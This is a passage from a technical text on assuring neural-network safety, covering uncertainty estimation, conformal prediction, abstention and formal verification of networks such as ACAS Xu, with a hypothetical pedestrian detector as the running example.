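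A Bayesian neural network replaces the single value of each weight with a probability distribution describing which values are plausible given the training data. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights and runs the network with each. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a long chain of complete sets of weights, which takes a lot of computation. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often a bell curve for each weight, which takes less computation but is less accurate. Monte Carlo dropout is also a rough approximation of this kind.

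All these methods produce $M$ probability estimates $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one image, with average $\bar{p}$. A standard formula splits the uncertainty of the average into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess and 0 for a certainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which engineers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, measures how much the networks disagree, which engineers interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

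Suppose four networks examine an image of a road in a downpour, and each gives a probability of 0.5 that a pedestrian is there. For an image of a person in an unfamiliar wheelchair, two give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both images, so the total uncertainty is one bit in each case. All of it is aleatoric for the downpour. For the wheelchair, each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

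Real cases are unlikely to separate so neatly. If all four networks learned from the same images, and none showed such a wheelchair, all four might give a probability of 0.02. Their disagreement would then be zero even though none had learned anything about the wheelchair. The networks might also disagree about the downpour because few training images showed heavy rain, and the formula would then count some of the unavoidable uncertainty as epistemic.

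Cima and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when sorting errors by duration. They associate an error that disappears in the next image with aleatoric uncertainty, and a run of errors with epistemic uncertainty. But they attribute such runs both to a shortage of training data and to inherently harder situations. A downpour, for example, can hide a pedestrian for many images in a row. The distinction matters little when deciding whether to slow down, because either kind of uncertainty is a good reason to do so. It matters more to developers who use it to decide what to fix. Mattei and Loureiro still describe reliable uncertainty estimates for deep learning as an open problem.

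Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI*, trained Bayesian networks to drive a simulated car and added a procedure to stop it when uncertainty was high. The disagreement term rose sharply as the car approached an obstacle. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the warnings began about 20 metres before a collision. Under firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 24 metres from 70 km/h. A warning at 20 metres could therefore prevent a collision in a town but would come too late at SMIRK's top speed.

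### Conformal prediction

None of the methods so far comes with a guarantee, so someone has to test whether their numbers are right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, produces a set or range of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with at least a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. The probability that the set contains the true answer is called its coverage, and $\alpha$ is the error allowance.

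*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with split conformal prediction. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian.

1. Engineers train the network on one part of their data and set aside $n$ other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, they compute a score $S_i$, here the difference in metres between the true distance and the network's estimate.
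3. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, the software reports the network's estimate plus or minus $\hat{q}$.

The proof takes only a few lines. The new case also has a score, $S_{n+1}$, which nobody can see because the true distance is unknown. Assume that the $n$ calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have come is equally probable. Then the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at most $\hat{q}$ whenever it ranks among the $k$ smallest, so

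$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 999 calibration cases and an error allowance of 1%, $k = 0.99 \times 1000 = 990$, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 3 metres and the network estimates that a pedestrian is 35 metres away, the software reports a range of 32 to 38 metres. The car can then brake as though the pedestrian were 32 metres away.

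The proof holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, though a poor network gets wide ranges. It does assume that the cases are exchangeable, and this assumption is easy to break by accident. Thirty successive images of the same pedestrian are nearly one case, so 999 images from 33 encounters are not 999 exchangeable cases. The guarantee can also fail when conditions on the road differ from those in the calibration data. Conformal prediction shares this weakness with ordinary calibration, which deteriorated under such shifts in a large 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

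When the error allowance is small, the main obstacle is collecting enough calibration cases. The threshold is finite only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which requires $n + 1 \ge 1/\alpha$. With an allowance of $10^{-5}$, engineers need at least 99,999 cases, and with exactly that many the threshold is the largest score among them. With fewer, the software has to report that the pedestrian could be at any distance. If each case is a real conflict, and conflicts arise once per 100 hours as in the running example, collecting 99,999 of them takes about ten million hours of driving.

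Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but a manufacturer draws one set and sells cars with one threshold. If that threshold is the largest of 99,999 independent scores, there is a 37% chance that its true error rate is above $10^{-5}$. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence that the threshold's error rate is no higher than $10^{-5}$ would need about 300,000 cases.

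Conformal prediction also works for classification. The pedestrian detector has two possible answers, "pedestrian" and "clear", and the score of each can be 1 minus the probability the network assigns to it. If the threshold is 0.93, the prediction set contains "pedestrian" whenever its probability is at least 0.07. If that probability is 0.20, the set contains both answers, which could be a signal to slow down.

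However, coverage over all images can be useless for safety. If one image in 200 contains a pedestrian, software that always outputs "clear" would have 99.5% coverage and miss every pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images with pedestrians, so that the 1% allowance applies to those. The calibration set then needs 999 images with pedestrians, not just any 999 images, which is why the ten million hours above count only conflicts.

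### From missed answers to expected harm

Coverage treats every failure alike, since the set either contains the truth or does not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses that come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that the software fails to mark. The software has a setting $\lambda$, with higher values more cautious, and the loss must never grow as $\lambda$ rises. If $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss, the engineer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

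$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$ even with that loss included, exchangeability implies that the expected loss on the next case is also at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and an allowance of 1%, the condition permits at most nine misses, because it adds one assumed miss to make 10 out of 1,000. This gives the same threshold as before, since nine scores lie above the 990th smallest. In a test on images of polyps (growths in the bowel), Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed the software to miss 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating the software on 1,000 images and testing it on the other 781. The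 software missed 9.87% on average.

An average of 10% of polyp pixels missed can mean that the software trims the edge of every polyp, which is probably harmless, or that it overlooks one polyp in ten completely, which is not. The guarantee covers only the error that the loss measures, so a team that cares about overlooked polyps should count those instead of pixels.

### Ninety-nine per cent on average

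The guarantee of conformal prediction covers the average case, which may be very different from the case in front of the car. Suppose that a tenth of conflicts happen at night, and that coverage is 99.9% by day and 91% by night. The overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.91 = 0.9901.$$

The software meets its 99% target even though it fails in nearly one in eleven night-time conflicts. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25.

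What a patient or pedestrian would want is conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for every input $x$ separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in \hat{C}(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x,$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the reported set. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the inputs vary continuously, any method that does so must report ranges of infinite average length. The reason is that no calibration case has exactly the same input as the new one, and without assumptions, the truth could behave quite differently at that one point.

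Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. A crude way to get it is to demand an overall error rate of at most $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, the error rate within it would be at most $\alpha$. To keep the error rate at or below 1% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of conflicts, this method needs overall coverage of 99.9%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give essentially narrower ranges than this one. For the detector's target error rate of $10^{-5}$ and groups as small as 1% of conflicts, the overall error rate could be at most $10^{-7}$, which requires at least 9,999,999 calibration cases.

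These results apply to guarantees for every possible group. If engineers instead name the groups in advance, such as day and night, they can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases, which guarantees the coverage in each group. But each group needs enough cases of its own. If a tenth of 999 calibration cases are at night, there are about 100 night cases, and with a 1% allowance the night threshold is the largest of their scores. With 98 night cases, there is no finite threshold. For the target of $10^{-5}$, twenty groups would need about two million cases in total.

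More recent methods try to get around the rigid division into groups. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, describe one by Gibbs and colleagues that handles overlapping groups, such as "night" and "rain", from a list fixed in advance. Lee and Ren themselves treat the error rate as a function that varies from input to input. Their method smooths this function over similar inputs and limits its size, usually by its root mean square, which gives extra weight to places where the error rate is high. In the day-and-night example, the average error rate is 0.99%, but the root mean square is

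$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.09^2} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. A limit of 1% on the root mean square would therefore rule out this pattern, which ordinary conformal prediction allows. It would still be a limit on a kind of average, and a small enough group could have a high error rate without breaking it.

Barber and colleagues show that whether coverage can be guaranteed among cases similar to the present one depends on how many numbers describe each case. If similarity means distance between inputs, their negative result applies again when each input consists of at least $2n+1$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases. A camera image with 500,000 pixel values meets this condition if the dataset has fewer than 250,000 images. The theorem treats pixel values as continuous and allows for any distribution of the data, so coverage may be easier to guarantee for real images.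 An engineer would still be wise to define similarity by a few quantities, such as light level, distance and speed.

None of this solves the problem of the unfamiliar wheelchair, because group-wise methods protect only the groups that somebody listed. If nobody thought to list such wheelchairs, the results for a larger group hide the misses.

### Abstention and its price

When the uncertainty is too high, a component can abstain, giving no answer and leaving the decision to something else. If the pedestrian detector acted only on the 600 detections with a confidence of 0.95, its error rate would fall from 16% to 10%. But it would abstain on the other 400 detections, 300 of which were right.

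Guaranteeing an error rate among the answers that remain is hard because more caution can raise it. If one of 100 answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes ten right ones, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. This breaks the condition that the loss must never grow as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes how the original work on risk control repairs this, by replacing each loss with the worst one at any more cautious setting. The repair is useless for abstention. The usual loss counts a right answer as 0 and an abstention as $\alpha$. After the repair, every right answer also counts as $\alpha$, which uses up the whole allowance, so the software has to abstain every time.

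Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, found a guarantee that does allow answers. He chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate among the answered calibration cases is at most $\alpha$. He then proves that the accuracy on new answers is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

$K$ measures how unstable the threshold is, as the largest number of places the threshold moves in the list of cases ranked by confidence when the engineer removes one case. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when high confidence usually goes with right answers. If $\mathbb{E}[K]$ is 5, then with 999 cases and an allowance of 1%, the last term is about 0.0099, so the guaranteed error rate is nearly 2%. With the same $\mathbb{E}[K]$, 99,999 cases and an allowance of $10^{-5}$, the last term is about $10^{-4}$, ten times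 the allowance. Reducing it to the allowance takes about a million cases.

Narteni (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, uses conformal prediction to decide in advance where a component may act. Her classifiers consist of if-then rules and are applied to problems such as collision avoidance for robots. She marks the region of inputs where the prediction set contains only one answer, such as "no collision", and a monitor can raise an alert outside it. The standard guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, so the rate inside the region can be higher. If the overall limit is 1% and the region contains a fifth of all cases, the error rate inside it could reach 5%, because all the errors could fall there.

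The drawback of abstaining depends on what happens next. A program that reads scans can pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, which mostly takes up the radiologist's time. The pedestrian detector can't defer to a person in the last seconds before a collision. If it abstains and nothing else applies the brakes, the result is the same as a miss. Cima and colleagues make the general point that even a perfect safety monitor guarantees only that the system will detect its failures, however frequent they are, and not that it will do its job.

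For the hypothetical car, let $p_{\text{wrong}}$ be the chance that the detector confidently misses a pedestrian in a conflict, $p_{\text{abstain}}$ the chance that it abstains, and $p_{\text{fallback}}$ the chance that the driver or another sensor then fails to stop the car. The chance of a failure to brake is

$$p_{\text{wrong}} + p_{\text{abstain}} \times p_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose the detector is never confidently wrong, abstains in 1% of conflicts and has a fallback that fails once in 100 uses. The failure rate per conflict is then $10^{-4}$, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the fallback would need a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in the conflicts where the camera's view was poor.

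Slowing down early gives the fallback more time, but the car often has to do it when nobody is there. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If it abstains on one image in 1,000, it does so 36 times an hour, or 3,600 times for every real conflict. Requiring several doubtful images in a row would reduce false alarms but use up some of the time that the early warning was meant to gain.

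## The case for mathematical proof of what a network cannot do

Calibration and conformal prediction both depend on a sample of cases. A network can pass a million tests and still fail on an input that lies between two of the tested ones. Advocates of formal verification therefore want a proof that holds for every input in a stated set, including those that were never tested.

Tests can leave wide gaps between the inputs they cover. Engineers tested ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace its main component, and each network takes five numbers as input. Spread over a grid of those inputs, 1.5 million tests would cover only about 17 values of each. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that such simulations cannot show that a network is free of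 faults. They introduced a method that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

### Properties and counterexamples

A property specifies a region of inputs and the outputs that the network must not produce there. For ACAS Xu, the region might be every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the forbidden output might be the advice that no turn is necessary. A verification tool searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that produces a forbidden output. One counterexample disproves the property. If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

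A verification tool is sound if it never declares that a property holds when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Safety depends on soundness, because an incomplete tool's occasional answer of "unknown" is frustrating but not misleading.

Some tools give up soundness for convenience. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it finds. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SobolBox answered two of 21 questions about image-generating networks wrongly.

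### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common building block in networks of this kind. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose an output $y$ above 1.5 is forbidden, so the property to prove is $y \le 1.5$.

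The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one step at a time. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method bounds each ReLU separately and does not account for their shared inputs, which prevent both from being 1 at once.

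Splitting the problem into two cases recovers this information. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so $y \le 1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, so again $y \le 1$. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the property holds. The bound is exact because $y = 1$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

Linear relaxation gets the same result without splitting. It replaces each ReLU by straight lines that lie above and below it. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z+1)/2$, so

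$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike intervals, are written in terms of the inputs. CROWN, a family of methods based on this idea, passes such lines through whole networks, usually on graphics processors. Any line $az$ with a slope $a$ from 0 to 1 can serve as the lower limit, since $\text{ReLU}(z) \ge az$. With a slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the result is $y \ge x_1 - x_2$, which could be as low as −1. With equal slopes it is $y \ge 0$, which is exact. α-CROWN, a version of the method, searches for the slopes that give the tightest limits.

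Lines are not always enough. Suppose the property is $y \le x_1 + x_2$, which is true because the difference between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. The relaxation above gives only

$$y - x_1 - x_2 \le 1 - x_1 - x_2 \le 1,$$

while the proof needs a limit of 0. Splitting solves the problem again. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y - x_1 - x_2 = -2x_2$, which is never positive, and the other case works in the same way.

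Branch and bound automates this combination. The software computes limits for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new limits for each. It discards every case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. β-CROWN also uses the assumption behind each case when it computes the limits. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, for example, $y$ equals $x_1 - x_2$, which can be −1 in the full square but is never below 0 where the assumption holds.

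Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. Practical tools depend on tight bounds that make most splits unnecessary.

### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

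The original ACAS Xu stores its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The system picks a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. That network then uses the distance, the two angles and the two speeds to score five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict" (no turn).

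Katz and colleagues based Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one by one as it searches for a counterexample, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions in 2 to 93 seconds, while two widely used general-purpose solvers answered none within four hours.

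The team then checked ten properties that engineers might want. One concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours.

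In one failed check, Reluplex found a case where a network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks with a result. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The mistake was in the property, and a proof of a badly chosen property would not have been useful, even though it would have been valid.

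Verification has become much faster since. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but the methods are also better.

### From advice to collisions

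Proving these properties does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each property covers a single use of a network, but a real encounter involves a new decision every second, and each decision changes the situation for the next. Closed-loop verification includes the aircraft's motion in the analysis.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis with assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from near-collisions, defined as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude.

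1. The software divides all the near-collisions into small groups with similar positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each group, it computes every situation from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks to see in which of those situations they would have given the advice that led to the near-collision, and discards the others.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, going back one second at a time. If no earlier situations remain, that group of near-collisions cannot happen. If the chain goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where an encounter begins, it describes a possible path from a safe start to a near-collision.

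The method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they go into the networks, which keeps the number of situations finite. A collision it finds might exist only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original system. The networks can therefore fail even under favourable assumptions, without sensor errors, slow pilots or an aircraft that turns unexpectedly. The rounded system could be proved safe, but only with stricter limits on the drone's own speed.

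Closed-loop proofs have also succeeded. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes safety proofs for two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. This does not contradict Bak and Tran, who studied different networks. In the 2026 competition, two tools resolved all 80 questions about the stability of a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone, and proved 68 of the properties. The proofs use a function that works like the drone's energy and must fall at every step until the drone settles. But a small neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

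Likewise, a proof that the detector finds a pedestrian in one image does not show that the hypothetical car will stop.

### What current tools can settle

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%.

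That average covers very different tasks. This table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera (generated images) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
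| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool answered every question about the largest network, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the questions unanswered for vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

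Proof time also depends on the size of the input region. In one test on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that the advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1 around the same point, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

The traffic-sign networks use a compressed design in which most numbers are only +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. This would be valuable to know before putting such a network in a car.

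People who submit benchmarks often remove the easy questions, so the shares in the table do not show how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. A better indication comes from 60,000 checks on networks trained to be verifiable, in which α,β-CROWN hit the limit of 1,000 seconds per check 5% of the time.

### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing replaces a complete proof with a statistical one, and can therefore handle networks of almost any size. The software adds random noise to every pixel value of an image, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and a large majority cannot become a minority.

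Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into an exact limit in 2019. Let the noise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the probability that the network answers "pedestrian" for a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within the distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

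The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the software estimates it from the noisy copies. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the detector labels all 10,000 noisy copies of an image "pedestrian". Then $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/10000} \approx 0.9993$ with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 0.80. Raising the confidence to 99.999% reduces $R$ only to 0.76.

The distance of 0.80 is a problem because it allows so little change across a whole image. In a camera image with 500,000 pixel values, changing every value by 0.0011 uses it up. That change is less than a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to the original detector, so the car would have to take the vote while driving. With 10,000 copies of each image and ten images a second, the network would have to run 100,000 times a second.

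Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, use conformal prediction to estimate the range of a large network's outputs. This gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The most important requirement for the pedestrian detector is that it must never output "clear" when there is a pedestrian in the image. But nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A formula that picked out exactly those images would itself be a perfect detector that the car could use instead of the network.

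Most proofs about images therefore concern a much weaker property called local robustness. An engineer starts with one image $x_0$ and asks whether the network $N$ gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel value differs by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$N(x) = N(x_0) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A proof of this kind covers more images than any test could check. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can rise or fall by up to two brightness levels, there are up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, versions of the picture. But a person would see all of them as the same picture. If a pedestrian in the picture takes a single step, many pixel values change by far more than two levels, and the proof no longer applies.

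The competition's closest match to the pedestrian detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that after any small change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This is progress on detectors, but a pedestrian 50 metres away would be hard to recognise at that resolution.

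Local robustness also does not mean an answer is right. If the detector misses the person in the unfamiliar wheelchair, a tool might well prove that it also misses them in every nearby image.

The connection to the miss rate is therefore weak. A proof that the detector is right throughout a set of situations rules out misses only within that set. Proofs alone could establish the target of $10^{-5}$ only if their sets contained at least 99.999% of all conflicts. Small boxes around test images contain almost none of the images that the car will meet. Engineers can report the share of test images with a proof, but this is a measured figure, and extending it to new images takes a statistical argument, such as a generalisation bound.

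Local robustness is still worth proving where small changes to the input are dangerous. Someone could alter an image to fool the detector, or slight sensor noise could cause an error in a borderline case. A proof rules out such failures near the images that engineers have checked, which a search for bad examples cannot do even if it finds none.

### Properties of scenes and physical quantities

Defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels is hard, so some engineers describe the scene instead. They train a second network to generate camera images from a few meaningful numbers, such as distances or angles. They then connect it to the network they want to verify and prove a property of the combination. The input region becomes a range of these numbers, which is easy to define.

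The competition includes a network of this kind that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it. In another benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a stated distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate should stay close to the stated distance. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. These networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary.

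Such proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wheelchair or a wet windscreen, the proof does not apply to images containing one. Engineers can check separately how closely the generated images match real ones, but they would have to do this by measurement. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI have a similar dependence, because their proofs rely on the quality of a model of the world.

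The MetaRoom benchmark projects its images from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, so it doesn't need a trained generator. Verification tools check whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. The best tools settled 99 of 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond.

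Verification works best when the inputs are physical quantities. Collins Aerospace submitted networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties require the estimate to move in the expected direction when certain readings change, and others require it to stay in a stated range under stated conditions. Engineers can write these properties from their knowledge of the machine, and seven tools settled all 62 questions. ACAS Xu also takes physical quantities as inputs, such as distance and speed, which have an obvious meaning that a single pixel value lacks.

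For the hypothetical car, this suggests proving properties of the parts that work with physical quantities. For example, an engineer could prove that the braking controller always brakes early enough, given the distance and speed of a detected pedestrian. A proof could also cover a simple monitor that triggers a safe fallback. Neither proof would help if the camera network failed to detect the pedestrian.

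### Networks trained for verification

Another reply is to change the network so that proofs become easier. In certified training, the software bounds the network's outputs over a small box around each training image, for example by interval propagation, and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network learns to give answers that are correct and easy to prove stable.

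Networks that allow such proofs are less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University submitted to the 2026 competition includes some of the best provable networks, and one of them classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. A tool can also prove for 66.0% of the images that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to two brightness levels. When the changes can be as large as eight levels, a network with the same design classifies 57.2% of the images correctly, and a tool can prove the answers for 35.5%.

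A pedestrian detector trained this way might resist tampering better but miss more people. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often someone tampers with the images compared with how often an ordinary pedestrian crosses the road. Losing even one percentage point of accuracy seems unacceptable if the limit is one miss in 100,000 conflicts.

A larger network can be harder to certify. A wider version of the first network classified 85.4% of the images correctly, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3%. α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second time limit on 14% of the images, compared with 7% for the narrower network, so some of the missing proofs may exist.

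### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every calculation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the next representable number is 100,000,008. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which differs between chips and software libraries. Rounding errors in a neural network are usually far smaller than in this example, but they can push an output over a threshold if the proof left almost no margin.

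Verification tools also round their own calculations. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic is slow. It regularly checked its accumulated error and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks made the results more trustworthy but did not guarantee soundness.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers check it by running the network with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that in cases very close to the boundary, the verdict still depends on how a particular computer runs the network.

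One solution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the one required. If rounding can change the small network's output by at most 0.001, a proof over the real numbers that $y \le 1.499$ guarantees $y \le 1.5$ on the actual computer. The engineer then needs a reliable limit on the rounding error for the software and chip in the car. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a faster graphics processor.

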